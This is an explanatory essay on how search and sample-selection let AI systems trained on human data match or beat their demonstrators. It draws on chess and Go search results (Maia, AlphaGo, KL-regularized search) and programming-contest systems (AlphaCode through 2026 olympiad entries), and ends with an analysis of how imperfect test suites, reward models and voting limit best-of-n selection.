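A network that imitates weak chess players can beat them if the temperature is low, but this gets harder as the players improve. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked at the public ratings of three Maia networks that play on Lichess. The weakest seems to outplay the people it imitates. But as the players in the training data get stronger, their ratings rise much more than the networks' ratings do. Maia 1900 learned from players rated 1900 to 1999, and Jacob and colleagues put it hundreds of Elo points below them, except in bullet chess, where people have very little time to think.

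This conflicts with the claim by Maia's developers that all nine networks play above the level of their training data. Jacob and colleagues are more specific because they separate fast games from slow ones. The distinction matters because a network that matches people only in bullet games hasn't matched their best play.

Go networks have had the same problem. Jacob and colleagues write that networks trained to imitate top experts and masters had not surpassed a mid-expert level on online servers.

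A likely reason is that strong players calculate, while an imitator has to choose its move in one pass through the network. The release notes for KataGo's human-trained network compare its output to a top player's "first instinct with no reading", where "reading" is the Go term for working out a sequence of moves in one's head. According to the notes, this is why the network predicts high-ranked players less accurately.

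### How the search works

Monte Carlo tree search adds the calculation that an imitator lacks. Starting from the current position, the program builds a tree in which each branch is a move. For each move a in position s, it stores the policy's prior probability P, the number of times N that the search has tried the move, and the average score Q of the positions reached through it. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe AlphaGo's version in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. Each simulation has four steps:

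1. **Selection.** The program follows the most promising moves through the tree until it reaches a position at the edge.
2. **Expansion.** It adds new moves there and runs the policy once to get their prior probabilities.
3. **Evaluation.** The value function estimates who will win. AlphaGo also finished the game with a fast, crude policy, which is called a rollout, and gave the winner of that game the same weight as the estimate.
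4. **Backup.** The program adds the result to the average of every move on the path.

In the selection step, the most promising move is the one with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The sum counts all visits to moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy rates as likely, and it shrinks each time the program tries the move. Early simulations therefore follow the policy, and later ones depend more on the scores. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the most-visited move, because one lucky evaluation can distort an average more easily than a visit count.

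Suppose there are two legal moves, a popular one with a prior of 99.99% and one that people almost never play, with a prior of 0.01%. Values are chances of winning, c is 1, and the program assumes that an untried move is as good as the popular one. By the formula, the search first tries the rare move after about 10,000 simulations. Drawing moves at random from the policy would take about as long.

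Once the program has tried the rare move, if that move turns out to give a 55% chance of winning against 50% for the popular one, nearly every further simulation goes to it, and it has the most visits after about 20,000 simulations. The program first tries the rare move much sooner, after about 100 simulations, if the popular move's average is ten percentage points below the value assumed for an untried move.

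Silver and colleagues note that this kind of search converges to perfect play with unlimited simulations. In principle, then, a human prior does not limit how well the program can play. But a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly 10<sup>360</sup> possible sequences. In practice the program can examine only a tiny fraction of them, and the prior and the value function determine which ones.

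### Which parts of AlphaGo came from people

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server. The players were ranked 6 to 9 dan, where 9 is the highest amateur rank on the server. The most accurate version of the network predicted 57.0% of moves in games left out of its training data, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier work. AlphaGo used a faster version that predicted 55.4%, because the most accurate one was too slow to be useful in the search, where it won only 5% of games against the faster one.

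They then copied the policy network and trained the copy with reinforcement learning. The copy played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself, and training raised the probability of the moves it had played in games it won. After training, the copy beat the imitating network in more than 80% of games.

Yet the imitating network worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, whereas reward training concentrates on a single best move. If so, the strongest player isn't necessarily the best guide for a search, because a guiding policy should be judged by whether it gives good moves enough probability for the program to try them.

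Training the value function required more games than the human record contained. When Silver and colleagues trained a value network on the KGS games, it memorised who had won, because positions from one game look alike and share the same result. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They instead had the reward-trained policy play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each, which gave errors of 0.226 and 0.234. They also found that a value function based on the reward-trained policy's games worked better than one based on the imitating policy's.

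The program that played matches therefore combined a policy and a rollout policy trained on human games with a value network trained on self-play. The rollout policy learned from eight million positions on another server. Silver and colleagues measured each part's contribution by removing parts and comparing the resulting programs' Elo ratings, with five seconds per move on a single machine.

| Version | Source of the learned parts | Elo |
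|---|---|---|
| Policy network, no search | Human games | 1517 |
| Search with policy network and rollouts | Human games | 2416 |
| Search with policy and value networks | Human games and self-play | 2177 |
| Search with value network and rollouts, and a simpler policy | Human games and self-play | 2077 |
| Search with all three | Human games and self-play | 2890 |

The first two rows are the most relevant because they compare an imitator with and without search, before any contribution from self-play. Search raised the rating by about 900 points, and adding the value network raised it by another 474.

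Silver and colleagues equate 230 rating points with about one human rank. Two commercial programs in the same tournament, Crazy Stone and Zen, had reached 6 dan on KGS and were rated 1929 and 1888. On that scale, the policy network alone was about 4 dan, weaker than all the people it learned from, and the version with search and rollouts was about 8 dan. That version also won 53% of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it four handicap stones, which suggests a rank closer to 9 dan.

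Adding search to parts trained on human data thus took the imitator from below its demonstrators to somewhere near the top of their range. This comparison is rough, because differences in strength between programs may not carry over to games against people, and no human played this version. The search also used some information from outside the human data, because every rollout ended in a position that the program could score by the rules of Go.

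In October 2015, a larger version of the full system, running on many machines, beat Fan Hui, a professional and the reigning European champion, 5–0 in formal games. It won the faster informal games 3–2. No program had previously beaten a professional in an even game on a full-sized board.

### Move 37

In March 2016, a later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Commentators called several of its moves unprecedented, and the most famous was move 37 of the second game. Google reported at the time that, according to its data, a human had a one-in-10,000 chance of playing that move.

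Move 37 is a clear example of search choosing a move to which the prior gave a low probability. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) presents it as the sign that AI techniques were ready for real scientific problems.

These low odds are weaker evidence that the move was beyond people. Google gave the same odds, one in 10,000, for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only loss. Moves this rare also turn up regularly in large collections of games. If each of the 29.4 million positions in the KGS data had offered one move with those odds, people would have played about 2,900 such moves.

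AlphaGo also relied on self-play to recognise that the move was good. In the version that played Lee, the value network had learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself, over several rounds of training. The prior learned from human games gave the move a small probability, and the value network helped the search pick it out.

### Starting from human games or from nothing

In 2017, Silver and colleagues compared the two kinds of training more directly. AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play. They also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves and winners of the KGS games, and built a similar player around it. The human-trained player was stronger at first, and its network predicted 60.4% of the human moves. AlphaGo Zero predicted human moves less accurately but became the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

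The human-trained player also learned its value function from human games, since the new design mostly avoided the earlier problem of memorising results. AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours to surpass the version that had beaten Lee, so the human-trained player was presumably weaker than that version. But that player learned from the games of KGS players, and the result doesn't show how well the same search could play with a network trained on the best professionals' games.

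AlphaGo Master reached superhuman play even though it began training by imitating human games. It used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero but kept some hand-designed features. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero later beat it 89–11 and was rated 5,185 to Master's 4,858. The two programs differed in several ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the human data alone. Master's results show that reward training can make a network much stronger than the people it first imitated, but they don't show that search alone can do so.

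Search remained important even when the program was trained without human data. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 when it played its most likely move without search, more than 2,100 points below the full program. AlphaGo's network trained to imitate human players had been rated 1,517. The two rating scales seem to be nearly the same, since the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,140 in one tournament and 3,144 in the other. Part of the difference between the two networks' ratings comes from AlphaGo Zero's network being larger and better designed.

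### Search with only human data

Jacob and colleagues isolated what search adds to imitation by using policies and value functions learned only from human games, with no self-play or rollouts. In chess they used Maia 1100, 1500 and 1900, each trained on roughly ten million games from a 100-point rating band. In Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. The search ran only 50 simulations per move.

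The first test measured how often the program's top choice matched the move the human played. The table gives the percentages for different values of c, the constant that sets how strongly the search favours likely moves.

| Network | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
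| Maia 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

With the right setting, search made every network better at predicting people's moves. The gains are small, but the standard error is only about 0.1 points. In earlier work on chess, search made predictions much worse. This may be because the search gave too little weight to the prior, which also reduced accuracy here (right-hand column).

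The gain was 0.2 points for players rated 1100 and 1.1 points for those rated 1900, and the best value of c was lower for the stronger players. Jacob and colleagues think that stronger players plan further ahead and respond to smaller differences in value. Search also helped each Maia network more when the network predicted players above the level it was trained on. So the changes search makes to a weak player's moves are at least partly similar to those people make as they improve.

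Search improved playing strength far more than it improved accuracy at predicting human moves. Jacob and colleagues had each version with search play 1,000 games against the same network without it. At some settings, the version with search won more than 90% of games and also predicted human moves more accurately than the network alone. By the Elo formula, a 90% score corresponds to a lead of about 380 points.

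Since Maia 1900 is hundreds of points weaker than the players it learned from, a gain of that size would bring it roughly level with them. Jacob and colleagues similarly conclude that a well-tuned search would match such players better, but they did not test this against people. The 90% figure also comes from games in which both sides sampled at a temperature of 1. At that setting, the network without search makes blunders that it would avoid at a lower temperature, so part of the lead may not come from looking ahead.

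Fifty simulations is a very small search, and more would probably make the program stronger, but the value function could become the weak point. A value function trained on games between players rated 1900 estimates who would win if such players finished the game. If these players usually mishandle a certain kind of position, the estimate will be too low, and the program may avoid such positions even when a better player would win them. A deeper search can correct this only where it reaches positions whose outcome is easier to judge.

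### A penalty for leaving the prior

Why does a program that searches for better moves still play like a person? *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, by Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), supplies an answer. They proved that the selection formula approximately solves an optimisation problem in which the program gains by choosing high-value moves and pays a penalty for departing from the prior:

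$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_a Q(s,a)\,\pi(a)-\lambda\sum_a P(s,a)\ln\frac{P(s,a)}{\pi(a)},\qquad \lambda=\frac{c\sqrt N}{|A|+N}$$

Here π(a) is the share of visits that move a receives, N is the total number of visits and |A| is the number of legal moves. The second sum is the KL divergence from the prior to the search's policy, which is zero when the two are equal.

If each move gets one extra visit for convenience, the search's selection formula becomes $Q(s,a)+\lambda P(s,a)/\pi(a)$. This is also the rate at which the objective rises as $\pi(a)$ increases, so each simulation goes to the move that improves the objective fastest. At the optimum, no move is better than any other to try next. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the solution as the policy that makes all the moves' scores equal.

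Jacob and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign in front of the penalty and a weight that grows in proportion to $c\sqrt N$. Both seem to be mistakes. A plus sign would reward the program for moving away from the prior, which contradicts their description. A growing weight would tie the program more closely to the prior the longer it searched. Grill and colleagues have a minus sign and a weight that shrinks roughly as $c/\sqrt N$, as does the 2026 paper. The experiments aren't affected, because the program uses the selection formula, which Jacob and colleagues give correctly.

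Because the weight shrinks, a human prior influences a short search strongly and a long search weakly. The table shows the share of visits that the rare move gets at the optimum in the earlier example, where the popular move is worth 50% and the rare move 55%. It assumes that c is still 1 and that the program already has both values. The last column uses the same weight but measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the search's policy to the prior.

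| Simulations | Penalty weight λ | Rare move's share, tree search | Rare move's share, opposite divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 400 | 0.050 | 1.3% | 0.03% |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 50% | 0.07% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 80% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 94% | 99.9% |

The rare move's share of play jumps once λ falls below 0.05, the difference in value between the moves. Tree search's penalty discourages rare moves only weakly because it averages over the prior. A move with a prior of one in 10,000 adds almost nothing to that average, however often the program plays it, and nearly all of the penalty comes from playing the popular move less. The opposite divergence averages over the moves the program plays. For a program that always played the rare move, it would equal the natural logarithm of 10,000, about 9.2. "Staying close to human play" can therefore mean quite different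 things under the two divergences.

A real search also has to discover the rare move's value, which in the example takes about 10,000 simulations if nothing is wrong with the popular move. Grill and colleagues describe this as a weakness of AlphaGo's successors, which need many simulations before they try some moves even once. Their program used the exact solution of the optimisation problem instead of the visit counts, and it did better than the original, especially with few simulations.

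### Beyond chess and ordinary Go

Ordinary tree search doesn't work when players move at the same time, as in the seven-player board game Diplomacy. For a version without messages between players, Jacob and colleagues designed a search method called piKL-hedge, which explicitly penalizes departures from a human-trained policy. They measured the divergence between the search policy and the human-trained one in the opposite direction from tree search, and report that the exact form hadn't proved critical for their uses.

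With a fairly strong penalty, the program predicted human moves as well as plain imitation and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of the imitator. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, it scored about 5% more than search with no penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. In mixed games among eight programs, it averaged 32.9%, against 31.3% for the best search without a penalty and 7.9% for imitation. The standard error on each score was up to 0.7 points, so its lead over search without a penalty is slim.

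Besides the penalty, a limit on the actions considered also kept the program near human play. On each turn, the program considered at most 30 actions per player, drawn from the most likely ones under the imitating policy. It could not choose an action outside those 30, however good that action was. This limit makes the search feasible in a game with a huge number of possible orders, but it also rules out a Diplomacy equivalent of move 37 unless the rare action happens to be among the samples.

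A more recent attempt to combine human style with high strength uses a July 2024 network, available on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, that predicts the moves of players of all ranks and from different periods. The release notes for KataGo 1.15.3 include an example set-up that adds search to this network's predictions of a 9-dan player's moves, and describe the result as "very strong (possibly mildly-superhuman)" while keeping a noticeable human style. However, KataGo's main network learned mostly by self-play, so the strength of the combination can't be credited to human games alone.

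## What has sampling and filtering programs achieved in coding contests?

Systems for programming contests have mostly drawn whole programs from a model and filtered them, because half a computer program usually can't be tested, whereas a Go program can score a half-finished game. In 2022 this method brought a model trained on human code to about the middle of the human field. The systems that beat the best contestants in 2025 and 2026 still sample and select, but their models were also trained by reward.

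In a typical contest, people get a problem with only a few example tests, write a program and submit it to a judge, which runs it on hidden tests. Codeforces, a contest website with over 500,000 active users, is useful for this question because its users also wrote many of the programs in the training data. A model's rank there compares it with roughly the same people it imitates, from beginners to some of the best programmers in the world.

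### AlphaCode

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe a system from DeepMind that worked in five steps:

1. They trained a transformer to predict 715 gigabytes of public code.
2. They trained it further on about 13,000 contest problems, with hundreds of human submissions for each. Many of these were wrong, so each carried a label marking it as correct or incorrect.
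3. For a new problem, the system drew up to a million samples, always with the label for a correct solution. It varied the programming language and the stated topic and difficulty to make the samples more diverse.
4. It ran every sample on the problem's example tests and discarded the failures, which were more than 99% of the total.
5. A second model wrote new test inputs. The system grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on these inputs and submitted one program from each group, largest group first, up to a limit of ten.

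The last step works like a vote, because correct programs tend to behave alike and form larger groups. A step like this was needed because thousands of programs passed the example tests. With the largest model, 0.73% of samples passed on average, or about 7,300 out of a million.

Li and colleagues simulated entering AlphaCode in ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average, 54.3% of participants did better than AlphaCode. Selection had brought it to about the middle of the field, and it mostly solved the easier problems. Without the limit of ten submissions, 48.8% of participants did better, but AlphaCode used an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved, compared with 2.4 under the limit.

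AlphaCode thus roughly matched the median contestant and did not surpass its demonstrators. But its ordinary samples were far worse. Fewer than 1% passed even the example tests, whereas 27% of the human C++ submissions in the training data were correct, as were nearly half of those in Python and Java. This comparison overstates the human advantage, because people can test a program before submitting it and skip problems they can't solve. Even so, most of the improvement from an ordinary sample to the median contestant's level must have come from selection.

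The model's training went slightly beyond imitation. It included GOLD, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a fixed set of existing programs and lets the model concentrate on solutions to which it already assigns high probability. Li and colleagues measured how much GOLD and other changes helped a smaller, one-billion-parameter version. The table shows the share of problems this version solved with ten submissions, after filtering by the example tests.

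| Version | 1,000 samples | 1 million samples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| With three other changes to training and prompts | 6.8% | 22.4% |
| With labels for correct and incorrect programs | 10.6% | 23.2% |
| With GOLD | 12.4% | 24.2% |
| With grouping by behaviour | 12.2% | 28.4% |

The labels and GOLD together added 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 samples but only 1.8 with a million. They seem to have made correct programs more common among the samples, which matters less when there are enough samples for the filter to find the rare ones. A model trained by plain imitation also did much better with a million samples than the GOLD-trained model did with 1,000. AlphaCode is therefore good evidence of what selection can achieve with a model trained on human code.

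It also shows how much sampling this takes. Increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to a million raised the share of problems the largest model solved from 21.0% to 34.2%. When ten samples were chosen at random, without the filter, drawing more samples gave no improvement. With perfect selection, the same samples would have solved considerably more problems.

### A better model needs fewer samples

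Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode built on Gemini Pro, a general language model. The developers trained several versions of the model with GOLD on about 30 million human programs for 15,000 problems, then on a smaller set of higher quality. The system again drew up to a million samples per problem. The example tests removed about 95% of them, leaving an average of 50,000. The system grouped the rest and kept the ten largest groups. A second Gemini model, trained to estimate whether a program was correct, picked the best program from each.

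In 12 contests with more than 8,000 participants each, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the problems, while the original AlphaCode solved 25%. Google DeepMind estimates that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of participants on average, and better than 99.5% in its two best contests. The best participants still did better. Some of the contests were in an easier division, so the percentile may overstate how AlphaCode 2 would rank among all users.

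AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples to match what AlphaCode achieved with a million. Much of the improvement came from the better model, though the selector had also improved.

### OpenAI at the 2024 olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual programming contest for school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each, divided into subtasks, and contestants keep their best score on each subtask. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in 2024 under the contestants' time limit and limit of 50 submissions per problem.

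The underlying model, o1, had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and OpenAI trained it further on programming in the same way. The rest of the system was a hand-built pipeline much like AlphaCode's. For each subtask, the system sampled 10,000 programs and grouped them by their outputs on 256 test inputs that the model had helped to write. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and test results, with weights tuned on earlier olympiads. It then submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

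| Method of choosing submissions | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50 | 156 |
| Hand-built pipeline | 50 | 213 |
| No selection before submission | 10,000 | 362 |

The live score of 213 put o1-ioi at the 49th percentile, again in the middle of the field, but these contestants were much stronger than the average Codeforces user. The score in the last row passes the gold medal threshold of about 360 points, so the samples contained enough good programs for a gold medal. In that row, however, the official judge is in effect the selector, and no human contestant gets 10,000 tries. The pipeline's own selection closed only about 28% of the gap between choosing at random and submitting everything.

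A later model, o3, did better without the elaborate pipeline. El-Kishky and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, enough for a gold medal. They ran the test after the contest, but checked that the problems weren't in the training data.

On Codeforces, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 without the sampling and filtering pipeline and 2214 with it. Most of that gain came from the simplest filter, rejecting programs that failed the example tests, which alone raised the rating to 2092. Further training gave a larger gain than the full pipeline, with an early version of o3 reaching 2724, higher than 99.8% of competitors.

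El-Kishky and colleagues conclude that large-scale reinforcement learning can replace hand-built selection. That is fair as a comparison of engineering methods, but o3 was still allowed 50 submissions per problem, chosen from 1,024 samples, and they don't report its score with a single sample. For some problems, o3 also checked its program within a sample by writing a second one that was slow but simple, running both on small inputs and comparing the results. This check, which o3 had learned to do itself, resembles the hand-built pipeline's separate step of generating tests and comparing outputs.

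Reward training had also changed what o3 was likely to write, so it was not simply a better model of how people program. Its success is evidence that sampling from a better model helps, but not that imitating human contestants more closely does.

### How much does each part contribute?

More recent work from NVIDIA separates these effects. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model and a large one on solutions and reasoning written by another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They then gave only the small model reward training on contest problems, although the large model's starting checkpoint had already had reward training.

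The selection method, GenCorrect, works in rounds. In each round it samples up to 200 programs, picks ten that differ from one another and submits them. The next round's prompt includes three of the earlier programs and the best scores so far on each subtask. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions the olympiad allows. The table gives scores on the 2025 olympiad, where a gold medal required 438.3 points out of 600.

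| Model | One sample per problem | First round | Best of 200 samples on each subtask | All five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, before training | 130 | – | 272 | – |
| Small, after training | 291 | 361 | 461 | 468 |
| Large, after training | 304 | 344 | 505 | 502 |

Imitating the stronger AI raised the small model's single-sample score from 130 to 280, slightly more than a perfect selector could have got from 200 samples of the untrained model. Reward training then added another 11 points.

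Selection still improved scores after training. For the large model, submitting ten programs chosen without feedback gained 40 points over a single sample, only a fifth of what perfect selection from 200 samples would have gained. The later rounds added another 158 points. In those rounds, the system could build on programs that had already earned points, so it was no longer just choosing among independent samples. Human contestants can also see their scores and revise their programs.

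A stronger starting model still needs a selector in these contests. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They sampled many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each group in turn. With only one sample per problem, the same model scored about 244, nearly 200 points short of gold.

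### Beating the best contestants

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours. At the 2025 finals, the best team solved 11 of the 12 problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 under the same time limit, though the last one took nine submissions.

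Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, including problem C, which no team solved. According to Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, this would have placed it second among the 139 teams. The best human team must therefore have solved every problem except C, so OpenAI's system solved one more problem than that team, and one more than all the teams solved between them.

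The margin was larger at the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, where 12 of the world's best competitive programmers took part. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. None of the finalists solved problems C or E, so the system again beat the finalists' combined results. It needed about three hours and several attempts to solve problem D, and longer for E.

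The finals also have a heuristic division, in which contestants compete for the best score on an open-ended task. OpenAI came second to the programmer Przemysław Dębiak in 2025. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won easily in 2026, on a problem the organisers had chosen to favour people. Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

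An AI agent won an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest, finishing ahead of 804 people. Its developer, Sakana AI, says the agent found a better algorithm than the one the problem setters had in mind. Heuristic tasks suit stepwise improvement because even an imperfect program gets a score.

OpenAI's system placed sixth at the 2025 informatics olympiad, behind five of the 330 human contestants. At the 2026 olympiad, Ficek and colleagues ran their large model live under the contestants' time, internet and submission limits, though the organisers didn't supervise the run. It scored 535.4. The best human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, as People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms. Ficek and colleagues later ran a simpler version five times, and it averaged 521.72, but its lowest score was 495.0, just below Xu's. The system is probably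 better than the best individual contestant on these problems, but it wouldn't win every time.

For the live run, Ficek and colleagues accepted worse samples to get more of them. They stored the model's weights with less precision, which lowered its single-sample score on the 2025 problems by about 40 points but let it write 3.7 times as fast. In the final round, they sampled 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200, ran them on tests the model had written, and submitted the ten that ranked highest.

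Developers have been less open about the other systems:

| System | Samples per problem | How it chose programs | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ICPC 2025 | No figure reported | An experimental model chose among its own programs and GPT-5's | General reasoning models with no special training for the contest |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, ICPC 2025 | No figure reported | Several agents proposed programs, ran tests and revised them | Included reward training on very hard programming problems |
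| Sakana AI's agent, AtCoder heuristic contest | No figure reported | Extra computation during the contest, using several models | Existing frontier models |
| OpenAI, AtCoder finals 2026 | No figure reported | A small program around the model to use more computation | A model comparable to GPT-5.6 |
| NVIDIA, IOI 2026 | 1,800 | Four rounds choosing 10 from 200, then one choosing 10 from 1,000 | Started from a reward-trained checkpoint, then imitated another AI, GLM-5.2 |

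None of these wins shows how well selection works with a model trained only on human programs. AlphaCode came closest to testing that, and it reached the level of the median competitor. Newer models trained on more human code would presumably do better with the same method, as AlphaCode 2 did, but contest results don't show whether they could beat the best human competitors without reward training.

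The human contestants also had much less computation. NVIDIA's system used up to 760 GPUs, and Ficek and colleagues describe their result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources.

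## How is the best answer recognised among many samples?

If a program drew a million answers from a model and returned one at random, the result would on average be no better than a single sample. Any improvement must therefore come from the way the answer is selected. In programming contests, example tests and an official judge provide much of the information needed to identify a good answer, but most tasks have neither.

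Two numbers describe a selector that accepts or rejects each answer: the probability τ that it accepts a right answer and the probability f that it accepts a wrong one. If a sample is right with probability p, the odds that an accepted answer is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\tau}{f}$$

The first factor is the prior odds that an answer is right, and the second is how much passing the selector multiplies those odds. If τ and f are equal, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. If f is zero, every accepted answer is right, however small p is.

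Reward models and human judges often rank answers instead of accepting or rejecting them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) treats ranking as a separate method. The difference matters most when every sample is bad, because a checker can reject them all, while a ranking still puts one first.

| Selector | What it can tell apart | Main weakness |
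|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Valid and invalid proofs of a formal statement | The statement may differ from the result people want |
| Test suite | Programs that fail a listed case and programs that don't | Wrong programs can pass |
| Learned reward model | Answers with higher and lower predicted quality | A bad answer can get the top score |
| Human judge | Work that seems better or worse to that person | Judges disagree, and may miss what they don't understand |
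| Vote among samples | Common and rare answers | The most common answer may be wrong |

### Proofs and tests

A proof checker comes closest to an f of zero, but it certifies only the formal statement it receives. Torres (2026) describes a recent example in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science. An OpenAI preprint gives an exact value for the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices. Its theorem allows calculations that use division, but the accompanying computer-checked proof covers only calculations without division.

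A more basic problem with tests is that a wrong program can pass them. Suppose 1% of a model's programs are right, and the tests pass all of those and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 samples, 100 right programs and 198 wrong ones pass, so only 34% of the accepted programs are right. Drawing more samples produces more accepted programs but doesn't change the share that are right. The table shows the chance of ending up with a right program when choosing at random from the accepted ones.

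| Samples | Perfect checker | Tests that pass 2% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 34% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that, in general, a flawed checker does almost as well as a perfect one when there are few samples, but accuracy reaches a limit when there are many. A test with few samples can therefore make the method look more promising than it is.

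Better checking raises the achievable accuracy much more than extra sampling does. If the tests passed only 0.1% of wrong answers, 91% of accepted answers would be right. Alternatively, adding a second test suite with the same 2% error rate as the first would raise the share to 96%, if their errors were independent. Running the same suite twice adds nothing, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that repeated verdicts on one answer are not independent.

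The ceiling also assumes that the program picks at random among accepted answers. If the wrong ones all fail in different ways, a vote among accepted answers could find the right one. AlphaCode did something similar by grouping programs that behaved alike. This works less well when many wrong programs make the same mistake.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the problem on two sets of programming tasks, including HumanEval, the handwritten problems that OpenAI had used to test Codex. For each HumanEval problem, they drew at least 200 samples from each model, accepted the programs that passed the original tests, and graded those with a much larger set of hidden tests. One incorrect program, which was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

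The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. Some models could not have matched a single sample from GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, even with unlimited sampling. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models write fragile programs because they understand the tasks less well. The formula predicts a similar pattern even if a weak model's mistakes are no harder to catch than a strong model's, because a lower p means a smaller share of the answers that pass are right. With the same 2% error rate, a model that is right half the time would have 98% of its accepted answers right.

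When the same study penalised a wrong program four times as much as it rewarded a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. Easy problems get solved in the first few attempts, so a program that first passes after many attempts is usually for a hard problem, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. In the example with 1% right answers, submitting an accepted answer loses on average if the penalty for a mistake is more than about half the reward for a right answer.

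These figures come from old models, and a minority of problems with poor tests caused much of the effect. The ceiling doesn't depend on the model's age, though each sample from a stronger model is more likely to be correct.

Rejecting right answers is usually less serious than accepting wrong ones, since more samples can make up for it unless the checker rejects every right answer. Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether that happens in practice, but *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) suggests that it does. An audit of the paper's own test suite found 28 defects, of which 24 made the suite reject correct work and two made it accept incorrect work. In one case, three models produced identical currency figures that differed from the reference answer because the reference included a scale factor that the task never defined. The researchers had first blamed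 the model for 27 of the 28 defects.

### Learned scores

A learned reward model can score answers that no program can test, but as the number of samples grows, its scoring mistakes become more likely to determine which answer is selected. Suppose one sample in a thousand is a bad answer that the reward model scores above every good one. The highest-scoring of ten samples will be such an answer about 1% of the time, and the highest-scoring of a thousand about 63% of the time.

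Bay and Yearick place learned reward models between two extremes. A perfect scorer would solve every problem that has a right answer among its samples, while one that favoured common answers would do no better than a vote. They cite Brown and colleagues' finding that both voting and reward models stop improving after several hundred samples. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) notes that a strong scorer, unlike a vote, can pick out a right answer that is rare among the samples.

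*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that most studies of best-of-n assume an accurate checker, which is rarely available in practice. Its theory uses coverage and the checker's errors to calculate how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible result.

### Voting among a model's own samples

Self-consistency returns the most common final answer among a model's samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, trace it to a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues. It works for the same reason as a vote among human demonstrators, except that the votes are samples from one model.

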